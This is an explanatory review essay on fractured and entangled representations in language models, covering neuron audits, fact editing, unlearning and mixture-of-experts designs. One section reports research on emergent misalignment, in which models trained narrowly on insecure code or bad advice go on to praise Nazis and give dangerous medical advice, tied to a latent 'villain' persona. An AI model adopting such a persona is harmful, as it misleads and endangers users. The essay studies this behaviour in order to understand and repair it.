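
A pole is one sign of a neuron's activation, positive or negative, so each neuron has two. Counting poles instead of whole neurons makes the figures more favourable to the neurons. V-shaped and round are natural opposites, but a neuron could respond to one thing when its activation is positive and something unrelated when it is negative, and still count as two clean poles. Any change to the neuron's outgoing weights would affect both responses.

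The estimates also depend on how much weak activity is included. One neuron responds most strongly to the *Titanic* and more weakly to stories of other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. Another responds to Donald Trump and, more weakly, to MAGA hats and people around him. The estimates also vary with whether activations are ranked by percentile or by their size relative to the strongest, and whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. Cammarata examined smaller samples more closely and found that, considering only strong activations, about 97% of cases were not arbitrary mixtures.

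Cammarata calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis, and says the score is only a rough guide. Early reviewers had felt lost without a number. The estimate is consistent with a large improvement over 2023, but it is too rough for the difference between 90% and, say, 80% to mean much.

Cammarata thinks most of the remaining apparent mixtures come from recursive generalization, in which a neuron gradually expands the range of things it detects. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then the word "diy", and eventually the phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Each step makes sense to someone who has watched the neuron change.

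But concepts that came to share a neuron for sensible reasons aren't necessarily independent. Spelling has nothing to do with home repairs, and if later training changed how the network uses this neuron for one, it could disturb the other. Kumar and colleagues' argument about learning in the wrong order also involves steps that were each useful at the time. Recursive generalization gives mixed neurons an understandable cause instead of an arbitrary one, but some of the results could still be entangled.

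### Measuring what neurons contribute

The audit classifies neurons largely by what activates them. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, also looked at what each neuron adds to the model's output. One neuron in Meta's Llama 3.1 activates on two seemingly unrelated kinds of text, mentions of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and questions about who wrote the fourth Gospel, and adds the name "John" in both cases.

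Shone and Dunlap estimate that a neuron adds two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. This is better evidence against entanglement than a list of activating texts, because it concerns what the neuron passes to the rest of the network. It doesn't count neurons that add unrelated concepts at different times, for example by changing sign.

They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning across most layers. If early and late neurons that promote a concept write it in the same way, later parts of the model can read it regardless of where it came from, which makes sharing easier. But a fact usually depends on many neurons, most of them for related concepts, and researchers have to change many of them to make the model get the fact wrong. That could be one computation that uses many clues or several separate routes to the same answer, and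 only a comparison across contexts could show which.

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical companion to the essay, traced what activates each neuron and how later components use it. The researchers studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token to a few of many blocks of neurons. Most neurons had either a single role or one that mattered far more than the rest, though some were genuinely polysemantic. The researchers also had AI agents write a short description of each neuron. From the description, another model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, but the passages that didn't activate it were random text, which is often easy to rule out. More impressively, the descriptions could be used to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in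 a collection of 10 billion tokens.

Tigges and colleagues also switched off the weakest 92.2% of activations in the chosen experts for each token, and the model's loss rose by only 2.9%. This suggests that weak activity, where a neuron's meaning is least clear, matters little to most predictions, although a small average rise could still hide serious damage to rare abilities.

Other models need more of their neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same 2.9% limit to 23 models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the total grew 36-fold. Even Goodfire's model needed 12% of its active neurons once the count included an always-on block that the original test had left untouched.

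These results weaken the claim that a few neurons do nearly all the computation, but they provide little evidence about entanglement. A larger model could use 20 times as many neurons because it draws finer distinctions or because it does more redundant computation. inneratom-ai plan to test the 90% figure directly by labelling neurons, which will be more relevant to entanglement.

The choice of text also matters. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) asks whether Goodfire's results hold for nonsense, malicious prompts and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt itself. This is relevant to the fracture hypothesis, which predicts the worst representations where training data are scarce. A neuron could appear to respond to one concept in common text and still mix concepts in rare subjects, which have little effect on an average.

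### Training models to be legible

Researchers can also train a model whose structure limits entanglement. In November 2025, OpenAI researchers described small language models with nearly all their weights held at zero, so that each neuron connects to only a few others. One model chose the right quotation mark to close a piece of text in a computer program by using one component that detects any quotation mark and another that distinguishes single from double. This small example is close to a factored representation. *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, an essay by one of the researchers, cites the work as progress toward simpler and more faithful circuits.

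At a given size, models with more of their weights at zero had clearer circuits but made worse predictions. Larger models improved this trade-off, but the researchers had trouble keeping circuits legible beyond tens of millions of non-zero weights, far fewer than a modern language model has. Good organisation itself may not be what made the predictions worse, because a model with most of its weights at zero also has much less capacity to store what it learns.

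Even a very small network can be hard to understand completely. *AlgZoo* (Hilton, 2026) describes models that the Alignment Research Center trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The largest one that its researchers believe they more or less fully understand has 32 parameters, and a substantial effort on a model with 432 failed. Their standard for full understanding is demanding, but the model in Cammarata's audit is far larger, with 32 billion parameters. Knowing what each neuron responds to evidently leaves most of the work of explaining a model undone.

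In December 2026, Jack Lindsey wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team had also found it difficult to give a complete account of a model's mechanisms. The team had long aimed for one, but now focuses more on work that could improve safety within 6 to 18 months. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* announced a similar change at Google DeepMind a year earlier.

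These decisions are not evidence of entanglement. Lindsey gives other reasons for the change, including the need to investigate misbehaviour in current models and the concern that these models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Even a well-organised model with billions of weights might be too complicated for anyone to describe in full.

### Whether legible neurons are good ones

Sheppard and colleagues responded to Cammarata's essay in November 2026. They argue that even if networks are easier to understand than people thought, interpretability research mostly describes representations and seldom evaluates them. Researchers might describe exactly what a neuron responds to without knowing whether the network would learn better if it were arranged differently.

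The small networks for |x| show why this is a serious objection. In the fractured network, one neuron responds to positive numbers and the other to negative numbers. Each is easy to interpret as doing a single job, but the network still has to learn everything twice, once for each sign. In OthelloGPT, a larger example, many neurons follow a clear rule for one part of the board, and the model needs separate versions of the rule for other parts. The layer that encodes A + B and A − B shows that neurons can also be hard to interpret in a well-organised network.

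Legible neurons therefore tell us much more about entanglement than about fracture. They are good evidence that large models don't generally mix unrelated concepts at random in their MLP neurons, although many researchers had expected such mixing because of superposition. The worst version of entanglement is therefore unlikely in those neurons. Milder versions remain possible, because related concepts can also interfere with each other, and the residual stream might still hold far more concepts than it has dimensions.

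The direct test is to change a neuron and see what else changes. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that single neurons steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. So a neuron can provide useful control over a concept, but changing it could still affect other concepts, since the trained methods might have side effects of their own.

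Comparing the neuron descriptions from these audits may help researchers study fracture. A catalogue of what every neuron does would let them search for neurons that do the same thing in different contexts. If a model had separate neurons for rising prices, rising temperatures and rising populations, researchers could check whether all three depend on a common representation of an increase. They could then retrain the model on prices and see whether its handling of temperatures also improved.

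## Editing, unlearning and retraining as tests of repair

Researchers often change models after training, usually for practical reasons such as updating a fact, removing dangerous knowledge or fixing bad behaviour. Each change also tests the model's representation, because it shows what else the change affects, as a weight sweep does in the skull network.

Correcting a fractured fact in one place should leave the old version in use elsewhere, while correcting an entangled one should also change unrelated things. Kumar and colleagues suspect that fractures could eventually become too numerous to repair. But a poor repair method can cause both problems even in a well-organised model, so a failed repair is evidence about the representation only if the method is good.

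### How to edit one fact

Suppose a model has learned that Ann runs a company called Acme, and Bob has since taken over. One family of methods, which Baser, Yildiz and colleagues (2026), in *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos*, describe, treats some of the model's middle MLP layers as a lookup table. When the model reads "Acme", the neurons in such a layer produce a characteristic pattern of activity called a key. The layer's output weights W turn the key into another list of numbers, called a value, which later layers use to produce the answer. The edit takes four steps:

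1. Use activation patching, one layer at a time, to find the layers that affect the answer most.
2. Record the key k that "Acme" produces there.
3. Keep the weights fixed and search for a value v* that would make the model answer "Bob".
4. Change W so that k produces v*.

The simplest formula for the last step is:

W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (k · k)

Multiplying the new weights by k gives exactly v*. For another fact with key q, the layer's output changes by:

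(v* − Wk) × (k · q) / (k · k)

If k = (1, 0) and q = (0, 1), this is zero and the edit leaves the other fact unchanged. If q = (0.6, 0.8), 60% of the change meant for Acme also reaches the other fact. Widely used methods such as ROME and MEMIT refine the formula to reduce unintended changes to the outputs for typical keys.

Overlap between facts predicts the side effects of editing in real models. Baser and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between the model's activity for two facts, edited one of them, and recorded how much the model's output for the other changed. They did this for 1,000 pairs, using five editing methods on three models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. The rank correlation between similarity and change ranged from 0.70 to 0.92. However, they chose pairs that covered a wide range of change, which tends to raise a correlation.

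The formula also suggests that this editing method would produce such a correlation in almost any network. Overlap isn't always a fault. Two facts about who runs a company should have similar representations in a well-organised model, and a good editing method would have to use whatever distinguishes them.

### Whether edits reach the consequences

The RippleEdits benchmark measures what else changes after an edit. *SUIT* (2025) reports results for 100 edits to facts about well-known subjects, made with three methods. AlphaEdit limits the weight change to directions that shouldn't affect a sample of other facts, and SUIT, the paper's own method, also restricts the directions it uses. The table shows the percentage of questions the edited model answered correctly.

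| Question, with an example | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logical consequence: which company does Bob run? | 18.8 | 21.0 | 25.7 |
| Fact about the new answer: where was Acme's head born? | 25.6 | 48.2 | 49.7 |
| Route through another subject: who runs the maker of this product? | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Another name for the subject: who runs Acme Inc.? | 13.1 | 100 | 100 |
| Other correct answers, where a question has several | 7.4 | 100 | 100 |
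| Unrelated fact about the subject: where is Acme based? | 22.0 | 59.7 | 50.0 |

The last three rows show that the results depend heavily on the editing method. MEMIT's edit seldom carried over to another name and usually changed other correct answers, which would have looked like severe fracture and entanglement if no other method had been available. Better methods removed both problems in this test.

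Small differences between the scores mean little. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) notes that the benchmark scores only edits that pass an initial check. In its own tests, 18 to 99 of the 100 edits passed, depending on the model and method, and MEMIT often failed on names that span several tokens. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 for several methods also suggest that some categories contain few usable questions.

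The best evidence of fracture here is that even the better editing methods scored only 21% to 26% on logical consequences. A model could store "Acme is run by Bob" and "Bob runs Acme" separately, so that correcting one doesn't change the other. Kumar and colleagues cite earlier research in which models trained on "A is B" failed to learn "B is A". On a strict reading, this is one piece of knowledge stored in two disconnected parts. But a phone directory sorted by name also allows easy lookup in only one direction, and we wouldn't usually call it badly organised.

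The survey *Memory in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a comparison in which methods that change weights passed fewer than half of the ripple tests, while methods that put the new fact in the prompt did better. Models can therefore work out at least some of the consequences of a new fact when it is in the prompt, so the editing methods are partly responsible for the failures. The comparison doesn't settle how a model stores facts, because reading a fact from a prompt may use different mechanisms from recalling it from its weights.

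*PropMEND* (2025) tries to solve this problem through the editing method, by training a second network to produce updates that spread to an edit's consequences. Such a method could succeed even in a fractured model by learning to correct many places at once. Its success would therefore be encouraging for repair, but wouldn't show whether the model is fractured.

### Removing knowledge

Unlearning tries to make a model lose a whole subject while keeping everything else. A common method uses one set of texts to forget and another to retain, and minimises:

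loss = error on retained text − λ × error on forgotten text

Each step takes a batch from each set. Gradient descent lowers the error on the set to be retained and raises it on the set to be forgotten, and λ sets how much forgetting counts. The weighted version puts the most emphasis on the predictions the model is most confident about. If the two subjects depend on the same weights, the two parts of the loss push those weights in opposite directions.

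Whether the most entangled facts are the hardest to remove depends on the unlearning method. *What the "Spotless" Mind Remembers* (2025) scored facts by how strongly they were connected to other facts. Before unlearning, the models recalled well-connected facts more easily, with average correlations of 0.39 to 0.51. After one unlearning method, the correlation was weaker but still positive. After a method based on raising the error, it was negative in all eight combinations of model and subject, averaging −0.14 to −0.25, so better-connected facts were now less likely to survive. The paper attributes this to repeated updates to the shared weights. These correlations are modest, but they show that entanglement does not always protect knowledge from removal.

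Low scores after unlearning also don't prove that the knowledge is gone. In *The Tokens Remember*, Baser, Nawal and colleagues (2026) found that edited or removed knowledge can persist in other forms, and that making an edit more robust disturbed more neighbouring facts. The fracture hypothesis would predict this persistence, but a method that changes only a few weights could also leave traces of a concept that the model stores in one place.

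### Confining a subject to chosen weights

Removing knowledge of a subject should be easier if developers decide in advance where the model will store it. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) do this by masking gradients during training, so that chosen examples update only a chosen region of the network. Deleting that region afterwards removes the capability learned from those examples. The method still confined capabilities to the chosen region when they applied the masks to only some of the relevant data.

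Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, used a later version of this method to vary entanglement. They trained six language models, each with 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia. In every layer they reserved one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons for biology, which made up about 3.7% of the text.

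Training on biology articles updated only the reserved weights. For a random tenth of the other articles, the researchers switched the reserved weights off, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. Training on the remaining articles updated all the weights as usual. One model had none of this training, and the others had it for the last 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of their training. The more of it a model had, the further apart its representations of biology and other subjects were.

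Wybitul and colleagues applied three ordinary unlearning methods to each model, rather than deleting the reserved weights. The methods used no information about where the biology knowledge was stored. They then compared the damage to other subjects after error on biology had risen by the same amount. With two of the methods, the damage was about four times lower in the most disentangled models than in the ordinary one. With the third, it was only 1.3 times lower, and the margins of error overlapped.

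This is the best evidence so far that entanglement makes repair harder, because only the model changed while the data and the unlearning methods stayed the same. However, the researchers acknowledge that the training changed more than entanglement. It concentrated knowledge of biology in a small part of the network, and that alone may make the knowledge easier to remove. The models also started with different error rates, so the same rise in error may not mean that they lost the same amount of knowledge.

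*Contrastive Representation Shaping for LLM Unlearning* (2026) leaves the original training unchanged and adds a term to the unlearning loss that pushes the features to be forgotten away from those to be kept. This made unlearning easier and more stable, so some entanglement can be undone after training.

Gradient routing might reduce entanglement but increase fracture. For example, the model can use the whole network to process biology articles, but training on them updates only the biology weights. If the model learns something about statistics from those articles that would also help with economics, that knowledge stays in the biology weights, and the model has to learn it again elsewhere.

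### When a narrow lesson spreads

Emergent misalignment, first reported in 2025, is a case of a change affecting more than it was meant to. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o to write code with security flaws. The model then also behaved badly on unrelated questions, for example by praising Nazis or giving dangerous medical advice. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) reports that 20% of the model's answers were misaligned on eight selected questions and 6% on a set of 48 chosen in advance.

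This may be harmful entanglement, since the quality of a model's code should have nothing to do with its opinion of dictators. Alternatively, the model may use one representation of what kind of character is speaking in every context. Someone who hands over unsafe code without a warning is probably careless or malicious, and would also give bad medical advice. In that case, training adjusted a shared trait, and the change spread because the representation was unified, as in the first of the tiny networks for |x|.

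The main control in the original work supports the shared-trait explanation. When the training prompts asked for the same flawed code for teaching purposes, most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared. If the code itself had disturbed unrelated parts of the network, the reason given for requesting it should have mattered much less.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, found a likely candidate for the trait. They made GPT-4o broadly misaligned by retraining it on incorrect advice about subjects such as health, law and car maintenance. They used a sparse autoencoder to find which of 2.1 million features had become more active. The most influential feature was normally active on the speech of morally questionable characters. Adding its direction to the original model's activity caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from the retrained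 models suppressed them.

The same spread occurred with reinforcement learning, in which the model received only a single number as a reward for each answer. Such a reward carries so little information that it could hardly create a villainous character from scratch, so the model probably had the character already.

Several other results point the same way:

- *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports that a rank-1 adapter, the simplest possible change to a weight matrix, is enough to cause the effect.
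- *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard* found that the general solution is more stable and efficient than one limited to the training task.
- An earlier research update, *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, describes models that gave bad medical advice but answered other questions normally. Training them required a penalty for changing their behaviour in other subjects, so the link can be broken, but ordinary training doesn't break it.

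*Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) instead attributes the misalignment to narrow training wearing away the model's earlier safety training. This can't be the full explanation, because Wang and colleagues saw similar misalignment after training a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests.

The trait involves more than one feature, though. Wang and colleagues found ten influential features, many of them related to sarcasm, and different training sets produced different mixtures of misbehaviour. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (2026), features for manipulation, sarcasm and role-play became more active across all the models tested, while features for refusal and empathy became less active. Of the 200 features that changed most in each direction, the majority had no obvious connection to alignment.

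### How easily the change reverses

If misalignment comes from a shared trait, a small correction on one topic should fix it on all topics. Wang and colleagues retrained their misaligned code model on correct examples for 35 steps of four examples each. Training on secure code reduced misaligned answers to 0.1%, and training on correct health advice, an unrelated topic, reduced them to 0.5%.

The model retrained on health advice remained more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Training could therefore remove most of the broad trait while leaving more of the coding habit, so the two were at least partly separate. Strong entanglement would have made it difficult to remove one without removing as much of the other.

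Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, give a reason for caution about quick reversals. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model alternately on good and bad financial advice, and about 40 good examples seemed to fix it so well that more bad advice had little effect. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, the apparent rapid recovery largely disappeared, and the model could become misaligned again. The same check would be useful for Wang and colleagues' result, especially with health advice.

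A correction can also miss the context in which the fault arose. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful conversation. The resulting model gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the prompt asked for answers in a format resembling code, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned, about ten times the rate for ordinary questions. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these prompts.

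Mixing the two kinds of data made the contrast much larger. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% helpful conversation gave misaligned answers 22.3% of the time under the code-like prompt. Without that prompt, the rate stayed below 0.4% in mixtures with up to 90% insecure code.

This resembles fracture, because the correction worked in one context and not in another. But the training data showed bad behaviour with code and good behaviour in conversation, so a model with a single representation of character could have learned to set it differently in each context. A fairer test would give corrective examples in several formats and check whether the correction also worked in a format left out of those examples.

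Nadaf's experiments also show how much the choice of tool matters. Before any harmful training, Nadaf compared a 14-billion-parameter model's activity when the same text appeared to come from a reckless speaker and from a cautious one. The differences lay in a few directions that were similar across four unrelated subjects. Removing those directions from the model's activity throughout the harmful training cut misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had almost no effect. Adding them to the model without harmful training produced misaligned answers up to 45.4% of the time.

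Removing the directions only after training eliminated just 36% of the misalignment, and three attempts to edit the weights failed. Nadaf attributes the failed edits to a poor choice of weight directions, which overlapped with the relevant ones about as much as chance would predict. One edit removed only 0.3% of the change from training. If that is right, the failed edits don't show that the fault is too widespread to repair.

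The successful intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow bad behaviour. Nadaf measured that behaviour with the same alignment scores, so the result can't show whether the skill and the trait were entangled or whether giving reckless advice in one subject is part of being reckless. Overall, the evidence favours a shared trait over random interference, but whether people can correct it at a single point depends on when and how they try.

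### Forgetting during further training

Catastrophic forgetting occurs when training on new material overwrites older abilities. *Towards Error Centric Intelligence I, Beyond Observational Learning* (2025) argues that it is a structural consequence of fractured and entangled representations. It treats the standard remedies as partial steps toward unified ones:

- Replay mixes old examples into the new training.
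- Regularisation penalises changes to weights, or directions, that mattered before.
- Parameter isolation gives different tasks different weights.
- Orthogonal updates move the weights only in directions that leave older outputs alone.

The earlier example with size = w and hue = w + b shows how the last of these works. With w = 2 and b = 1, ordinary training toward a size of 3 moves the weights in the direction (1, 0), which also raises the hue. The hue depends on the direction (1, 1), so subtracting the part that the two directions share leaves:

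(1, 0) − ½(1, 1) = (½, −½)

One step now gives w = 2.5 and b = 0.5, and repeated steps approach w = 3 and b = 0, where the size is right. The hue stays at 3 throughout. The better update avoids the damage without first reorganising the network.

This approach is limited by the number of weights. The network has only two, so protecting another output that depends only on b would leave no direction in which to change them. A large model has many more available directions, but also many more outputs to protect. The other remedies have drawbacks too. Replay needs examples of everything worth keeping, regularisation can slow new learning, and isolation prevents what is learned on one task from being used in another, which could create fracture. Evolving a population of models is another possible remedy for forgetting.

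Current methods reduce the damage considerably but don't eliminate it. Baser and colleagues report in *The Tokens Remember* that ordinary fine-tuning had side effects 5.2 times as large as those of targeted editing. But in the RippleEdits results, even with the better editing methods, models correctly answered only 50% to 60% of the questions about unrelated facts on the same subject.

Unified networks can also forget. If new training introduces a wrong rule into a mechanism that many tasks share, performance on all of those tasks gets worse, and the damage would be greater in a unified network than in a fractured one. Forgetting supports the hypothesis only if the old and new learning are compatible and a better-organised network of equal ability would have kept both.

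*Winter Is Over for Continual Learning* (2026) argues that the field should look beyond how representations form and consider how agents built on large models organise their knowledge over time. An agent that kept new facts in notes could avoid many weight changes, but it would still need the underlying model to apply those facts consistently. Keeping notes would therefore avoid some of the problems caused by fracture without repairing it.

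### An experiment to separate bad representations from weak tools

To tell the two apart, researchers need models whose organisation they already know, and gradient routing could provide them. Two small language models could learn the same invented facts from news stories and quiz questions. In one model, each kind of text would update different weights, so that the model stores every fact twice. In the other, both kinds would update one shared block of weights that is too small to hold two copies. Deleting the news weights from the first model should leave its quiz answers intact, which would confirm that it has separate copies.

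The researchers would then correct some of the facts in each model, using several editing methods and ordinary retraining. The corrections would draw only on news stories, and the tests would use quiz questions. If a method fails even in the model that stores each fact once, the problem lies in the method. If it works there but fails in the model with two copies, it can detect fracture.

The last step is to apply the methods that pass this test to an ordinary model that is as accurate as the unified one. If corrections fail to carry over between news and quizzes, fracture is probably the obstacle to repair, but if they carry over as well as they do in the unified model, it isn't.

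## Specialist models combined into one system

Developers could build a system from specialist models, each with its own weights for a narrow range of tasks, instead of repairing one large model. Training one specialist can't overwrite another's weights, which limits interference. Developers can also replace a specialist without retraining the rest.

The obvious objection is that if a physics specialist and an economics specialist each learn arithmetic separately, the combined system is fractured by definition. Each specialist may also be fractured and entangled internally, because its developers still train it by conventional gradient descent.

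How fractured the combined system is depends largely on how it divides the work. Specialists in physics and economics would each need their own arithmetic, but a single arithmetic specialist that served every subject would be close to the unified ideal.

Kumar and colleagues are undecided about the mixture of experts, the most common design. They think it might help by keeping different abilities apart, or do harm by making several experts relearn the same principle. It might also change little, because each expert is itself a large network.

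### A mixture of experts inside one model

In a mixture of experts, each layer of a transformer has many small MLPs, the experts, where an ordinary (dense) model has one. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, describe the standard design, which processes each token in four steps:

1. A small component called the router computes a score for every expert from the token's current activity, x.
2. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive numbers p₁, p₂ and so on, which add up to 1.
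3. The k experts with the highest values of p process the token, while the others do nothing.
4. The layer adds up the results:

output = Σ pᵢEᵢ(x) + output of any shared experts

Here Eᵢ(x) is the output of expert i, the sum covers only the k chosen experts, and shared experts are active for every token. Suppose there are four experts with p values of 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05, and k is 2. If the first two experts output 4 and 2, and there is no shared expert, the layer outputs 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 2 = 2.6. All the experts use the same attention heads, so they are much less independent than one might expect from their name.

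This design gives a model many more weights without much more computation per token. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a dense model and a mixture on the same 130 billion tokens. Each used about 1 billion parameters per token. The mixture scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional subjects, compared with 33.0% for the dense model. But the mixture had 14 billion parameters in total, all of which normally have to be in memory. That extra capacity could explain its higher score even if its representations were no better organised.

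Developers usually add a load-balancing loss so that no expert sits idle:

L = n × Σ fᵢPᵢ

For n experts, fᵢ is the share of tokens that go to expert i and Pᵢ is that expert's average p. If two experts share the work equally, L is 2 × (0.5² + 0.5²) = 1. If one expert has 90% of both f and P, L rises to 2 × (0.9² + 0.1²) = 1.64.

This loss could encourage fracture, because if one expert did all the arithmetic and arithmetic was common, the loss would push some of it onto other experts. *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025) reports that most redundancy between experts appears early in training and that the load-balancing loss makes it worse.

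### What the experts specialise in

Experts in a standard mixture-of-experts model mostly don't specialise in subject areas. When Wang, Bhagia and Min grouped tokens by which experts processed them, the groups corresponded to categories such as prepositions, proper names and definite articles.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of Specialization*, found that a small group of experts received most of the routing in every subject and in all three models they examined. This "standing committee" seemed to handle syntax and the structure of reasoning, while less active experts supplied knowledge of particular subjects. This is evidence against the duplication objection, since subjects that need the same general skills appear to use the same experts. The evidence isn't conclusive, because one expert could still contain separate mechanisms for different subjects.

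Several studies have looked for duplication among experts. *Experts Exhibit Structured Redundancy* (2026) examined two models with 64 and 128 experts per layer. The experts' outputs varied along fewer effective dimensions than there were experts (at most 63% to 65% as many), so fewer experts might be able to do the same work. However, experts with overlapping outputs don't necessarily duplicate a computation. For example, one expert might raise the score of "8" when completing a sum, and another when completing a date.

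*Is MoE Routing a Huffman Code?* (2026) compared the 256 experts in each layer of a Qwen model by how often they were active for different kinds of arithmetic and at different stages of a solution. The average cosine similarity was above 0.886 in every layer. This is weak evidence that the experts duplicate one another, because the measure is high for almost any two experts that are active across all the categories. For example, an expert that divides its activity among four kinds of step as 30%, 30%, 20% and 20% has a similarity of 0.92 to one that divides it as 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%. Even two experts with identical profiles could be active on different arithmetic problems.

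Removing experts is a more direct test. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) removed seven of the eight active experts from one layer at a time in the open model OLMoE. In the early and middle layers tested, this raised the loss by less than 0.083 on average. In the last layer, removing only two raised it by 0.155. The experts in the earlier layers may duplicate one another, or a single layer may contribute so little that later layers can make up for the missing experts.

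Experts may not be the right units to compare. *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries* (2026) found that the neurons selected for a subject were spread over several experts, though a minority of experts held most of them. According to *MoE Lens* (2026), when a mixture has relatively few experts, several of them can each cover the same set of unrelated concepts, which would be both duplication and entanglement.

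### Grouping experts by topic

Wang, Bhagia and Min designed EMO, a mixture-of-experts model whose experts form groups by topic. During training, EMO averages the router's probabilities for each expert over a whole document and keeps a pool of the highest-scoring experts. Every token in the document must then use experts from that pool. The pool size varies at random between documents, and training uses no topic labels.

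The resulting groups correspond to topics such as health, US politics and film reviews. They also work well alone. When the researchers kept only the most relevant quarter of the experts for each subject, accuracy fell by about 1 percentage point in EMO and more than 10 in a standard mixture. With an eighth of the experts, it fell by about 3 points in EMO and 15 in the standard mixture. The complete EMO model scored lower than the complete standard mixture on four of five sets of tests, and about 1 point lower on average across all five.

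This is good evidence of modularity, but a modular model can still be fractured. If the physics experts work without the others, any arithmetic they need must be in their own weights or in the parts that all topics share. If it is in their own weights, the economics experts probably have another copy. The standard mixture may do badly on this test because different subjects rely on the same general experts, which would make it less modular but more unified.

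Researchers could test whether one group of EMO's experts benefits from another's training by teaching the physics experts a new arithmetic operation and then testing the economics experts on it. Wang, Bhagia and Min retrained a group of 32 experts and put it back into the full model, which improved but did not match the retrained group working alone. This suggests that developers could update groups separately, but it doesn't show whether the other groups benefit.

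### Experts trained apart and then joined

Another approach trains the specialists separately from the start. Branch-Train-Merge, from 2022, made several copies of one model and trained each on different data. To answer a prompt, it averaged the copies' predictions, giving more weight to the copies that best predicted the prompt. If two copies gave "Paris" probabilities of 0.8 and 0.4, with weights of 0.75 and 0.25, the combined probability was 0.7. A successor called BTX combined the trained copies' MLPs into a mixture of experts, but the whole mixture then had to be trained on all the copies' data.

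Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025), in *FlexOlmo*, removed that last requirement, so that organisations could contribute to a model without sharing their data. Their method has four steps:

1. Train an ordinary model on public data.
2. Give each data owner a copy of the model with a second set of MLPs, initially identical to the first. The owner trains only the new MLPs and their router weights, and keeps everything else fixed.
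3. Put all the owners' MLPs side by side as experts and combine their router weights into one router.
4. Optionally, train the router a little more on public text that resembles the private data.

Training each specialist jointly with the same fixed public model gives the specialists something in common. When Shi and colleagues left out this joint training, the average score fell from 46.7 to 38.8. Both scores are for systems built without the optional fourth step. Evidently, networks trained separately become too different to work well together.

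The table shows scores for a version with four experts: the public one and specialists in mathematics, code and educational text.

| Model | Average | Mathematics | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public model | 36.9 | 8.1 | 1.0 |
| Mathematics specialist alone | 42.5 | 50.4 | 18.1 |
| Code specialist alone | 27.5 | 6.0 | 22.4 |
| Branch-Train-Merge | 43.4 | 21.2 | 22.3 |
| FlexOlmo | 47.8 | 50.7 | 17.3 |
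| One mixture trained on all the data, equal computation | 46.3 | 49.4 | 22.2 |
| One mixture trained on all the data, twice the computation | 51.5 | 53.4 | 27.0 |

FlexOlmo did slightly better than a jointly trained mixture that used the same amount of training computation, but that mixture saw only half as much data because joint training takes about twice as much computation per token. When given equal data, the jointly trained mixture did clearly better. FlexOlmo also wrote worse code than its code specialist, so combining the experts lost some of that specialist's ability.

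In a separate comparison, Shi and colleagues added mathematics and code experts to a stronger public model. The combined model averaged 52.8, compared with 49.8 for a dense model that started from the same point and had equal further training. But the combined model needed 2.5 times as much computation to run.

Removing an expert worked as hoped. Without the news expert, an eight-expert version got worse at writing news but hardly changed on unrelated tasks.

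The table also shows that the code specialist was worse at mathematics than the public model, so it evidently didn't develop strong mathematics of its own. The combined system probably depends on the mathematics expert for most of that ability. More basic skills and general knowledge are initially duplicated across the experts, because each one begins as a copy of the public model's MLPs. Correcting that knowledge in one expert would leave the others unchanged. The copying also duplicates any fractures in the public model.

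### Replacing one expert

*Train Separately, Merge Together* (Morrison, Adhikesaven et al., 2026) extended this approach to the later stages of training, in which a model learns to follow instructions and solve problems by reinforcement learning. The researchers added experts for mathematics, code, tool use and safety to a 7-billion-parameter model. These stages change more than the MLPs, so they also let each specialist adjust some shared weights, then averaged the resulting versions of those weights.

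Replacing the code expert with a better one raised the code score by 16.5 points. Scores for knowledge, reasoning, mathematics, tool use and safety changed by no more than 0.5 points. This strongly supports the claim that developers can improve one part without damaging the others.

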